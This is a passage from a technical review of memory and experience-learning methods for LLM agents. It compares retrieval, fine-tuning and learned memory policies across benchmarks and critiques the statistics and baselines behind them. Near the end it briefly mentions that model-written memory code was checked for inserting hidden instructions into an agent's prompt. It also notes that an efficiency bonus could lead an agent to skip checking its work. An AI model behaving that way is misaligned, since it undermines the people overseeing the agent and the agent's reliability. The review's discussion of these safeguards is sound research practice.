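The first term is the average entropy of the list when the pair is known. The second is the mutual information between the list and the pair, which measures how much the choice of pair affects the list. ParamMem's module takes no cases as input, so its entropy has no second term.

Suppose the model warns of either a sign error or an off-by-one error. Given pair A, it warns of the sign error 80% of the time, and given pair B, 20% of the time. The entropy of the warning is 0.72 bits with either pair alone. If the program draws each pair half the time, the two warnings are equally common overall and the entropy is 1 bit, so changing pairs adds 0.28 bits. If the pairs had no effect on the warning, changing them would add nothing.

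This may explain why retrieval alone barely made an untrained model's hypotheses more varied on HumanEval+. Fine-tuning without retrieval also added little variety there. In all four combinations of model and coding benchmark, the gain from CoMem exceeded the combined gains from retrieval alone and fine-tuning alone, which is consistent with the model learning to use the cases. A more direct test would compare several lists the model writes from one fixed pair with lists it writes from different pairs.

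CoMem's advantage in accuracy is smaller. The ParamMem column in this table refers to ParamAgent-plus, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model | DoT-bank | ParamMem | CoMem | CoMem minus ParamMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | +0.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.7% | +1.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B | 85.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% | +3.3 |
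| | Qwen3-8B | 88.1% | 93.7% | 95.1% | +1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B | 50.4% | 53.5% | 54.7% | +1.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 56.4% | 59.7% | +3.2 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.9% | +1.3 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | 68.0% | 80.6% | 78.6% | −2.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 83.5% | 85.6% | +2.1 |

Most of CoMem's gains over ParamMem are between 1 and 3 points. CoMem scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good, but several of the differences are too small to trust individually. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts, a two-point difference is about four of the 180 questions.

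Shen, Shen and Yao suggest that CoMem did worse than ParamMem on MuSiQue with the 4B model because CoMem's warnings covered too few kinds of reasoning error, while ParamMem supplied several ways to approach the question. When they used the 8B model to advise an 80-billion-parameter agent, the two methods performed about equally well. The larger agent may already avoid many of the mistakes a small model can predict.

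CoMem did better than ParamMem on four of five sets of unfamiliar problems. After training on ordinary programming problems, for example, CoMem raised the score from 45.5% to 50.2% on BigCodeBench-Hard, where programs must combine several software libraries.

### What the agents learn from each retry

These agents can retry after a failure, so a score of 83% for one of them can include questions it first got wrong. How much a retry helps depends on what the agent finds out after failing.

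For programming problems, ParamAgent and CoMem receive the results of visible or model-written tests, much as a developer can run a program before submitting it. Separate hidden tests determine the final score.

For mathematics and Wikipedia questions, the feedback is much more helpful. ParamAgent is told whether its answer is right, and the program stops as soon as it is. A question therefore counts as solved if any allowed attempt succeeds. A user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't provide this feedback. CoMem also relies on a check of correctness.

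Telling an agent that its answer is wrong can even reveal the right one. In one HotpotQA question, the agent has to pick which of two Russian scholars was known as a mathematician. If its first answer is wrong, it only has to give the other name. Half of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in the ParamMem test involve comparisons, which often offer only two choices. That probably helps explain why Reflexion nearly doubled the single-attempt score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 40.3% to 78.7%.

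Neither paper compares its method with plain retries, where the agent gets the same feedback but no reflections or notes. A rough calculation shows why this comparison matters. On HumanEval, a single attempt solved 59.2% of problems and ParamAgent solved 82.9% in up to five attempts. To match it, plain retries would have to solve about 58% of the problems that the first attempt failed. If each of those problems had a 20% chance of success on every retry, four retries would be enough:

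$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

Plain retries are also cheaper. The researchers report that running HumanEval cost about $0.176 with ParamAgent and $0.009 with single attempts, so a plain agent could try each problem about 19 times for the same money. A 5% chance of success on each of the 18 retries would be enough to match ParamAgent.

The real requirement would be higher, because the model has almost no chance of solving some problems and extra attempts at them are wasted. More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program passes the visible tests. The calculation shows only that plain retries could plausibly account for much of the gain, not that they would do better.

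One result from *ParamMem* comes closer to an equal-cost comparison. It is for a version called "model-based reflection", which seems to use the module's notes without the agent's own reflections. On HumanEval, this version cost about the same as Reflexion and solved 78.0% of problems to Reflexion's 76.2%, a lead of three problems. On HotpotQA, it cost less than a third as much but scored 61.7%, well below Reflexion's 71.3%.

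The comparison between CoMem and ParamMem is fairer because both methods get two rounds of attempts, so retries alone are unlikely to explain CoMem's small lead. Both methods give the agent advice before its first attempt, but the main tables count success on any attempt. A first-attempt score would show whether the advice helps when nobody can check the answer.

Retroformer similarly leaves open whether making the agent's choices more random could have achieved some of what the reflections did, and more simply. Its agent runs at temperature 0, where a retry without a reflection would mostly repeat the first attempt. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the effect of the reflections, and they acknowledge that a higher temperature could encourage exploration.

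### Training can reduce variety

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them, which can make its behavior less varied. Bae and colleagues saw this in a fine-tuned search agent that usually visited rooms in an order from its training data. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) measured the effect more precisely with tic-tac-toe and three related board games. A computer can work out the best moves in these games, so the researchers could tell whether a model's moves had become less varied only because it was playing better.

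They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on board positions, each paired with one of its best moves. To measure variety, they asked the model for a move eight times in the same position and computed the entropy of its choices. They compared this with the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. For a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them optimal, a model that picks an optimal move with probability $p$ can have an entropy of at most

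$$H^{\max}(p) = h_2(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k),$$

where $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If three of six legal moves are optimal, a model can play perfectly and still have an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits by choosing evenly among the three. A model that always makes the same optimal move has an entropy of 0.

The variety of the model's moves fell early in training, often before the model was accurate, and it fell much further than better play required. Training on all the best moves for each position preserved more variety. Doing this alone often made the model less accurate, but it worked better when the training examples also explained the consequences of each move.

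Raising the temperature did little to restore the lost variety. When Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, the entropy of complete games rose by 0.73 for the original model but by only 0.09 for the fine-tuned one. This is a concern for ParamMem, which relies on a high temperature to produce different notes. If fine-tuning has made one note far more likely than the others, random sampling will keep producing it.

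ParamMem doesn't seem to have collapsed in this way. Yao, Chen and colleagues sampled ten notes for each HumanEval problem, and the trained module's notes varied more than the original Llama model's, even when that Llama model had written the training data. Each training example lists several mistakes, which may help preserve variety, much as training on several good moves does.

The CoMem researchers grouped similar hypotheses on coding problems and measured how evenly each method's output was spread across the groups. With Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning without retrieved cases made the output less evenly spread than it was before training. CoMem's output was the most evenly spread in nearly every comparison.

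The board-game results come from small games and mainly one model, and they concern single moves, not written advice. But they show that sampling from a fine-tuned model doesn't always produce variety. Changing only the prompt can also reduce variety. With a prompt found by an automatic method, the original model played somewhat better, but the number of distinct games in 200 against a simple opponent fell from 96 to 6.

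### Storing histories and skills in adapters

Adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA trains, can also hold an agent's history. *Parameters as Agentic Memory* (2026) introduces PAM, which rewrites overlapping pieces of past conversations in several ways and trains an adapter on the results. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, PAM did better than methods that only retrieve text, especially on questions about time. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a method that updates an adapter while the agent is still working on a task. Hu and colleagues consider memory in a model's own weights better suited to broad knowledge than to short personal details, because adding a memory requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation and can erase old memories.

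*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o write programs that control a character in the video game Minecraft, then trains a smaller model on the successes and on pairs of failed and corrected attempts. Crafting, gathering and combat each have a separate adapter, so learning to fight can't overwrite the weights used for crafting. After training on all three in turn, PEAM had lost none of its early crafting ability, while a model with one shared adapter had lost 32% and a fully fine-tuned model 79%. If the smaller model fails, GPT-4o takes over.

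PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 trials, compared with 18 for Voyager, an agent that retrieves saved programs. It used about 4,600 tokens per task, while Voyager used 31,200. The token saving is clear, but it's uncertain whether PEAM succeeds more often. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018 from a paired test, but with a net lead of five trials, the exact two-sided version of that test can't give a value below about 0.06. PEAM also needs Minecraft to confirm whether each program worked, both when choosing what to train on and when deciding whether to call GPT-4o.

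## Can an agent learn to manage its own memory?

ParamMem and CoMem put experience into the weights of a model that writes advice. Other systems keep experience as readable text and train the memory policy that manages it. Hu and colleagues describe a gradual shift from hand-written policies to ones in which reinforcement learning shapes some, and eventually all, of the decisions.

In many earlier systems, a programmer settled each decision in advance:

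| Decision | A rule fixed by hand |
|---|---|
| What to write | Traj-Bootstrap saves every successful trajectory |
| What to merge | ACE removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings |
| What to delete | ReMe drops a lesson after five or more retrievals if at most half of those tasks succeeded |
| What to retrieve | ExpeL fetches the two most similar successes on ALFWorld |
| What to ignore | ExpeL ignores none of its lessons, whatever the task |

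A fixed rule for retrieving memories will suit some situations badly. For example, an agent on its third task has little worth retrieving, and one that keeps repeating a failed action may need to search its memory differently.

### The credit problem

In reinforcement learning, the program has to work out which choices led to the reward, which is hard when the choices are about memory. Suppose an agent writes a lesson about pans after task 10 and first needs it in task 60. The outcome of task 10 can't show whether the lesson is useful, and by task 60 the program has made many other decisions about the memory. Even if the agent succeeds in task 60, it might have found the pan without the lesson.

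Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took on an easier version of the problem, in which the delay lasts only until the end of the task. Their agent, REMEMBERER, stores a table of past situations. Each record holds the task $g$, the observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and a value $Q$, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect after taking that action. After a step that earns reward $r_t$, the program computes a new estimate and blends it with the old one:

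$$Q' = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(g, o_{t+1}, a),$$

$$Q(g, o_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(g, o_t, a_t) + \alpha\, Q'.$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of times that value has been updated, so each new estimate changes it less than the one before. In the experiments, most tasks ended within five steps, and the researchers replaced the "max" term with the rewards that actually followed. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a click three steps before a perfect purchase is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If the same click later leads to a worthless purchase, averaging in a 0 lowers its value to about 0.36.

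These values rate single actions, while Traj-Bootstrap's score rates whole trajectories. When the agent reaches a similar page, the program shows the model the recorded actions with high values as "encouraged" and those with poor values as "discouraged". The model then predicts values for the actions on the current page, and the program carries out the encouraged action with the highest predicted value.

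After practicing on only ten tasks, REMEMBERER with GPT-3.5 solved an average of 39% of 100 WebShop tasks, compared with 36% for ReAct and 29% for GPT-3.5 with two fixed examples. Its advantage over ReAct was mostly consistency. Across three choices of starting examples, REMEMBERER scored between 37% and 41%, while ReAct scored between 30% and 42% and did better than REMEMBERER with ReAct's original example.

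On WikiHow, a set of 70 navigation tasks in a phone app, REMEMBERER solved 93% and the model with fixed examples solved 90%. REMEMBERER's success rate fell to 81% without the discouraged actions. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that failure labels barely stopped a model from copying earlier programs, so a warning may work better when it is about one specific action and comes with an alternative.

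People still set much of REMEMBERER's memory policy. They wrote the first records (four steps on WebShop, two on WikiHow) and built tables defining which kinds of page or instruction count as similar. Performance also stopped improving early in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt has room for only a few records at a time.

### Giving rarely used lessons a chance

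A program that favors memories with a good record can keep retrieving the first lesson that happens to work and never try others that might be better. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a bonus to lessons that the program has rarely retrieved.

RetroAgent writes a lesson after each attempt and gives it a usefulness $u_i$ of 0.5. Whenever the program retrieves the lesson, it moves $u_i$ part of the way toward the outcome of that task. For a new task $x$, it discards lessons whose similarity $s_i$ to the task is below 0.4 and ranks the rest by

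$$S_i = \alpha\, s_i + (1-\alpha)\left(u_i + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n_i, 1)}}\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the program has retrieved lesson $i$, $N$ is the total for all lessons, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus and equals 1. The weight $\alpha$ balances similarity against past usefulness. The bonus follows the upper confidence bound, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options.

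The following made-up example has $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 retrievals so far and room for one lesson in the prompt.

| Lesson | Similarity | Usefulness | Times retrieved | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for pans on stoveburners | 0.80 | 0.70 | 40 | **0.75** | 0.92 |
| Look for pans on countertops | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.63 | **1.16** |

The bonus makes the program try the countertop lesson instead of choosing the stoveburner lesson again. Suppose the agent then fails four tasks in a row with the countertop lesson. The lesson's usefulness falls to 0.30, and its bonus shrinks because the program has now retrieved it eight times. Its score drops to 0.91, just below 0.92 for the stoveburner lesson, so the program switches back. The experiment used up four tasks, so exploring is only worthwhile if the agent has many more tasks ahead of it.

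The bonus made a clear difference on WebShop. In this test, Qwen2.5-7B learned to shop through reinforcement learning, reading lessons in half of its practice attempts. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| How the program chose lessons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 74.7% ± 2.7 |
| Similarity | 70.1% ± 5.5 |
| Similarity and usefulness | 69.5% ± 8.7 |
| Similarity, usefulness and bonus | 78.6% ± 1.6 |

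Adding past usefulness to similarity did not help by itself. Runs without the bonus did worse than using no lessons, but they varied so much that the difference may not be real, and there is no sign that they were better. With similarity alone, the program retrieved many lessons more than 15 times, while with the bonus it retrieved most of them about five times.

The full RetroAgent also rewards partial progress and trains the model to judge its own attempts. It solved 82.3% of WebShop tasks with retrieval and 77.1% without retrieval at test time, so most of what it had learned was evidently in the model's weights.

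### Learning how to search the memory

RetroAgent applies the same $\alpha$ to every task. *ExpHarness* (2026) trains a small model, the copilot, to set the balance for each task. The lessons form a graph that links similar ones. For a new task, the copilot chooses two numbers from 0 to 100. One controls how far the search spreads from the closest matches to linked lessons, and the other controls how much weight past usefulness gets relative to similarity. A separate model does the task, and its weights never change, so a developer can replace it.

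During training, the program runs each task with and without the retrieved lessons. If the scores are $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{without}}$, the reward is

$$r = (s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}) + \eta\, s_{\text{with}}.$$

When a score can only be 0 or 1, the copilot receives a reward of $1 + \eta$ if the model succeeds only with the lessons, $\eta$ if it succeeds either way, 0 if it fails either way, and $-1$ if the lessons turn a success into a failure. This partly solves the credit problem because a lesson gets little credit for a task the model could already do. TQG-Exp also compares runs with and without memory. The comparison requires a second run of every training task, and a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

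Across ten benchmarks of questions, mathematics and code, Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.6% with ExpHarness, 62.1% with MemRL, the strongest alternative, and 51.9% without memory. The paper reports the 7.5-point lead over MemRL as a 12.1% improvement. The larger Llama-3.1-8B gained less, with a relative improvement of 4.5%. On ALFWorld and AppWorld, the improvements over the strongest alternative were larger, at 21.4% for the 3B model and 12.7% for the 8B model.

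### Learning what to write and delete

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called the memory manager, to decide how to change a memory of facts from long conversations. Whenever a speaker mentions something worth remembering, the memory manager chooses whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing.

In one example, a user says he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained manager treats the second statement as a contradiction and deletes the entry about Buddy. The trained manager updates the entry to include both dogs.

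Nobody labels the correct operation. The program applies the memory manager's choice, and a second model answers a question using the changed memory. The manager earns a reward if the answer exactly matches the reference answer. To shorten the delay between an operation and its reward, each training example combines a partly built memory with a piece of conversation relevant to the question. This makes it much easier to tell which operations helped than in real use, where a question about a stored fact may come months later or never.

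The researchers then train the answering model in the same way. It receives 60 retrieved entries and learns to pick out the relevant ones. They train on only 152 questions from LoCoMo, the test of long conversations, and test on another 1,307. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct. Mem0 uses the same four operations with a model that hasn't been trained to use them. The imitation version learns from examples of GPT-5 doing the work.

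| Model | Mem0 | Imitation of GPT-5 | Memory-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 61.1% | 61.5% |

Training helped a great deal, but most of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 4 points with Llama and almost nothing with Qwen. Those results are for the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms. The other did slightly worse than imitation with both models. Reinforcement learning's main advantage here is that it needs no stronger model to copy. The scores combine the effects of two trained models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better record-keeping and how much from better answering.

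### A controller that learns during use

All of Memory-R1's training happens before it is used. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemCon, which learns while the agent works. MemCon adds a small controller to an existing memory. The controller is a table of numbers, so it can choose an operation without calling a language model.

At each decision, the controller picks one of nine operations based on eight features of the situation, including the type of task, the size of the memory and whether the agent has just repeated an action. Five of the operations retrieve from the memory in different ways, including one that rewords the query when the agent is stuck. The other four supply a plan from an earlier success, merge entries, delete entries or do nothing. The controller favors operations with a high learned value but, like RetroAgent, gives a bonus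 to those it has rarely tried in the same situation.

The reward for a task that takes $T$ of at most $T_{\max}$ steps is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}] + 0.3\,\max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \tfrac{T}{T_{\max}}\right).$$

Completing a task in 15 of the 30 allowed steps earns a reward of 1.15. The controller credits its last memory decision with the full reward and each earlier decision with 90% of the credit given to the next one. The controller needs no training set, although the researchers tuned its settings on 30 separate ALFWorld tasks.

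The main tests added MemCon to G-Memory, which stores past tasks, trajectories and lessons in a graph. With GPT-4.1-mini and the simplest of three agent programs, the ALFWorld score was 43.3% without any memory, 59.7% with G-Memory and 67.9% with MemCon added. The controller alone accounted for 5.2 of the 8.2 points MemCon added, and reusable plans and a rule for two-object tasks accounted for the rest. The gain on ALFWorld was zero with the second program and 0.8 points with the third. Averaged over six benchmarks, MemCon scored 2.6 to 4.2 points higher than G-Memory alone and used 11% to 24% fewer input tokens.

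Some of the paper's numbers don't seem to fit together. It gives both a single-run score and a five-run average in twelve cases, and the two match to the decimal every time, which would be very unlikely by chance. The paper describes its results with two other models as single runs of 100 tasks, but some of MemCon's scores there, such as 81.6% on ScienceWorld, can't come from one such run. The general pattern may well hold, but small differences and the reported significance tests deserve little weight.

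The most relevant experiment for the credit problem is a sequence of 400 tasks. "Maintenance" here means merging and deleting entries.

| Tasks | Fixed rules | Controller without maintenance | Full controller | Full controller with credit from later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 44% | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| 101–200 | 48% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| 201–300 | 47% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| 301–400 | 45% | 56% | 64% | 65% |

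Maintenance lowered performance by one point in the first hundred tasks but raised it by eight in the last hundred. By then, the full controller had 176 lessons in memory, compared with 398 without maintenance. In a study of only the first 100 tasks, maintenance would not have seemed worthwhile.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule misses this delayed benefit, since it credits maintenance only for the outcome of the current task. In the last column, a deletion also receives some credit for the next five tasks. This improved the overall score by only half a point, or two tasks in 400. Five tasks may be too short a period for benefits that took more than a hundred tasks to appear.

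### Searching over whole memory designs

All of these systems learn within a structure that people designed. ALMA, the system introduced in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026), searches for the structure itself. A designer model, GPT-5, writes each memory design as a Python program that specifies what to store, how to organize it and how to retrieve it.

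To score a design, ALMA fills the memory with records of practice tasks, then measures how many new tasks an agent solves with it. GPT-5 reads the results and logs of up to five earlier designs before it writes new ones. ALMA tends to pick earlier designs that scored well and that it has seldom picked, so GPT-5 can still build on a mediocre design with a promising idea. The search produced 43 designs for each benchmark.

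ALMA avoids much of the credit problem because it judges the whole design by tasks that come after the memory is filled, so it doesn't need to identify which stored item earned a reward. However, scoring each design takes a complete round of practice and testing.

The table gives average success on ALFWorld, TextWorld and two games, Baba Is AI and MiniHack. ALMA used GPT-5-nano as the agent during its search, and the researchers tested the best designs on tasks not used in the search.

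| Memory | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Retrieved trajectories | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ReasoningBank | 7.5% | 40.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| G-Memory | 7.7% | 46.0% |
| ALMA's designs | 12.3% | 53.9% |

ALMA's learned designs gained 6.2 points over no memory with GPT-5-nano and 12.8 points with GPT-5-mini, and had the highest average with both models. However, with GPT-5-mini, Dynamic Cheatsheet beat ALMA's design on Baba Is AI, 38.0% to 33.3%. The scores suggest a test of about 14 puzzles, each tried three times, so the gap would be only two attempts.

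Among the hand-made designs, simply retrieving similar trajectories had the highest average with both models. The test may have favored it somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the memories for every design that needed a language model, and systems such as ReasoningBank depend on well-written lessons.

The designs that ALMA found differ in ways that suit the tasks. For ALFWorld and TextWorld, they store details such as room layouts and where objects are relative to each other. For the two games, which need more planning, they keep libraries of strategies.

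*AutoMem* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searches a much smaller space. It divides a memory into four parts: what it records, how it stores the records, how it retrieves them and how it maintains them. These parts have 5, 5, 6 and 4 options, which makes 600 combinations, though some options don't work together. After each round of tests, a model examines the failures, sets aside those unrelated to memory, such as those caused by a broken tool, and decides which part of the memory caused the rest. Its written diagnosis guides the next round. Because the options are fixed, the search can't invent new ones, but it can change one part at a time.

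AutoMem's designs beat the strongest hand-made memory by an average of 2.8 points across three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, with two models. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the best randomly sampled design scored 69.7%, compared with 67.8% for the best fixed memory. That lead is only about three questions and is partly luck, since the design was the best of many random draws, so the result mainly shows that the hand-made designs are not hard to match.

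The best combination of parts changed with the benchmark and the model. Some combinations that did well on one benchmark did worse on another than using no memory. The parts also depended on each other. For instance, a good retrieval method can't make up for records that contain nothing useful.

### Do learned policies transfer?

If the best memory depends on the task and the model, a policy trained in one setting may not suit another. The most direct test is MemCon, in which Jiang and colleagues trained a controller on ALFWorld and then used it on three other benchmarks.

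| Controller | ScienceWorld | Planning problems | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (G-Memory's fixed rules) | 34.0% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| From ALFWorld, with no further learning | 35.0% | 33.3% | 21.8% |
| Trained from scratch | 38.0% | 35.0% | 22.4% |
| From ALFWorld, then still learning | 39.0% | 36.7% | 23.0% |

The ALFWorld controller was barely better than fixed rules without further learning. Starting from it roughly halved the number of tasks the controller needed to stabilize on the first two benchmarks.

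Memory-R1 had more success with new material. After training only on LoCoMo, it also outperformed the alternatives on two other conversation benchmarks. But all three benchmarks test memory of what people said, so these results don't show that the policy would help an agent that takes actions.

In *MemFactory*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a related skill, keeping a running summary while reading long documents, with mixed results. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 47% to 57% on one of the main tests but fell from 3.3% to 2.0% on a different kind of test. The larger Qwen3-4B improved on both, by about 5 points and 1.6 points.

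Transfer between models looks more promising. ALMA's designs helped GPT-5-mini even though the search had used only GPT-5-nano. But results with GPT-5-nano, the weaker model, were a poor guide to how much the designs would help GPT-5-mini. On ALFWorld, a simpler search that always built on the best design so far produced a memory that scored 11.9% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 12.4% for ALMA's. With GPT-5-mini, the simpler search's memory scored 77.1% and ALMA's scored 87.1%.

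*ExpHarness* tested what to carry over when a developer replaces the model that does the tasks. Carrying over both the stored lessons and the copilot gave results closer to those of training from scratch than carrying over either one alone.

### What people still choose by hand

People still make many choices when a policy is learned, and some of these matter as much as the learning. MemCon's designers gave each operation a starting value, such as 0.5 for retrieval and −0.2 for doing nothing. When every operation started at 0 instead, the ALFWorld score fell from 67.9% to 64.2%, so the designers' guesses accounted for almost half of the improvement over fixed rules. The designers also chose how finely the controller distinguishes situations. With much finer distinctions, it rarely met the same situation twice, and its score fell to 61.2%.

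People also define the operations. Memory-R1's manager can't mark an entry as doubtful or ask the user which of two statements is true, because its four operations include neither. ALMA leaves far more open, but it still requires each memory to have one function for updating and one for retrieving.

The reward and the training tasks determine what the policy learns to keep. Memory-R1 is rewarded for answering questions. If no training question depended on a speaker's allergies, nothing in training would reward the manager for keeping them. An efficiency bonus like MemCon's could likewise discourage an agent from checking its work. ALMA raises a further concern because a model writes the code that runs the memory. Xiong, Hu and Clune ran that code in isolation and had people inspect the designs for harmful behavior, such as inserting hidden instructions into the agent's prompt.

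## When should experience be retrieved, written down or trained in?

Two memory methods are hard to compare when each agent has learned from different experience. The most useful tests give two agents the same experience. One agent reads it as text, and the other is trained on it.

Sarukkai and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train gpt-4o-mini on the trajectories from their best Traj-Bootstrap pools, then ran it without any examples in its prompt. They compared it with the ordinary gpt-4o-mini, which retrieved examples from the same pools before every action.

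| Benchmark | Retrieved | Trained in |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 93% | 96% |
| Wordcraft | 69% | 74% |
| InterCode-SQL | 82% | 79% |

Neither approach did better on every benchmark. A three-point gap is about four games on ALFWorld and seven questions on InterCode-SQL, so the differences are small, even as averages over five runs. But the trained agent did about as well without reading 6 to 10 retrieved examples at each step, so it takes much less compute to run.

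Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) ran a similar comparison with written lessons in *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*. GPT-4o read failed practice runs and wrote short hints, such as to check that a container is open before putting something in it. One agent saw three hints at the start of each task. The researchers collected its successful runs on the practice tasks, deleted the hints from the records and fine-tuned the same model on the edited records, so the model learned to act as if it had read the hints. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on successful runs from an agent that never had hints.

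| Agent | ALFWorld, 14B model | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 14B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints, no training | 79.9% | 26.5% | 38.5% | 13.0% |
| Hints in the prompt | 82.1% | 71.3% | 43.5% | 8.5% |
| Trained on runs without hints | 85.5% | 62.7% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained on runs with hints | 91.0% | 73.9% | 43.5% | 22.5% |

In every column, training on the hint-guided runs did at least as well as showing the hints in the prompt. But on WebShop it barely beat training on ordinary successful runs, so the hints added little there. The 7B model did worse on that task with hints in its prompt, apparently because they drew its attention to the wrong product details. A small model that can't follow written advice may still learn from runs guided by it. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

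### New kinds of task

Both studies tested agents on the kinds of task they had practiced, which favors training. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on new kinds of task. They split ALFWorld's six task types into two groups, trained models on one group and tested them on both. A rule-based expert supplied all the trajectories. Agents with retrieval saw two of these at the start of each task.

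| Agent | Familiar types, Ministral 3-8B | New types, Ministral 3-8B | New types, Gemma 3-4B | New types, Qwen 2.5-7B-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no training | 54.8% | 47.5% | 4.9% | 54.1% |
| Training, no retrieval | 98.6% | 34.4% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Training, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3% | 67.2% | 3.3% | 68.9% |
| Training with retrieved runs in the prompt | 97.3% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 91.8% |

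Training alone worked very well on familiar task types but poorly on new ones. Training the model with retrieved trajectories in its prompt gave the best results on new types. This seems to have taught the model how to use examples as well as how to do the practiced tasks. CoMem applies a similar idea to written advice.

Retrieval had an advantage in this test because its pool included expert trajectories for the new task types, while the training data did not. When the pool covered only the familiar types, the untrained Ministral model solved 11.5% of tasks of the new types, compared with 34.4% after training. Retrieval therefore helps with a new kind of task mainly when somebody has already recorded a relevant trajectory, but adding one to the pool is much easier than training the model again.

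A retrieved run can help even if it failed. Without retrieval, the Ministral model failed all 61 games of the new types on its first attempt. On ALFWorld, the version trained to use retrieved runs still did substantially better on a second attempt when it could read its own failed one. On ScienceWorld, rereading its own attempts made it worse. Ferraz and colleagues suggest this is because the ScienceWorld training data were less varied.

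Gains from training can look very large when the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, describes an agent whose success rate rose from 1.7% to 43.3% after fine-tuning. The test used new random versions of its training tasks.

### Experience distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning on a trajectory also teaches a model the mistakes in it. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called experience distillation. The agent attempts a task several times with its earlier attempts in the context. The same model, acting as a teacher, then reads a condensed version of the whole record and writes what it would now do at each step of those attempts. A student copy of the model learns to make the same decisions without seeing the record.

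Suppose the agent began by opening cabinet 1 and much later found the pan on stoveburner 2. The teacher has the whole record, so it can write "go to stoveburner 2" as the first action, and the student learns to go there first.

If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\tau$ is the full experience and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, the student's weights $\theta$ minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid h_t, \tau)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

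The loss is low when the student assigns a high probability to the teacher's decision $a'_t$. The method never carries out the teacher's decisions, so it needs no further runs in the environment. In practice, it packs many decisions into one training sequence, which approximates this formula and takes less than a tenth of the time.

They tested the method on 749 software-engineering tasks and six text adventures. The adventure scores are percentages of the maximum points.

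| Agent | Software tasks solved | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the experience | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Distillation kept about 65% of the benefit of having the experience in the context on the software tasks, and 93% on the adventures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same records gave almost no benefit. Sarukkai and colleagues got much better results from it, probably because they trained only on successful trajectories, whereas these records included the failed trials that came before each solution.

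However, the agents were tested on the same tasks that their experience came from. For the software tasks, the researchers kept only records that ended in an accepted solution after more than one trial. The agent with experience in its context could therefore reread a solution it had already found. The student could likewise have learned many task-specific answers, such as the pan's location in one kitchen.

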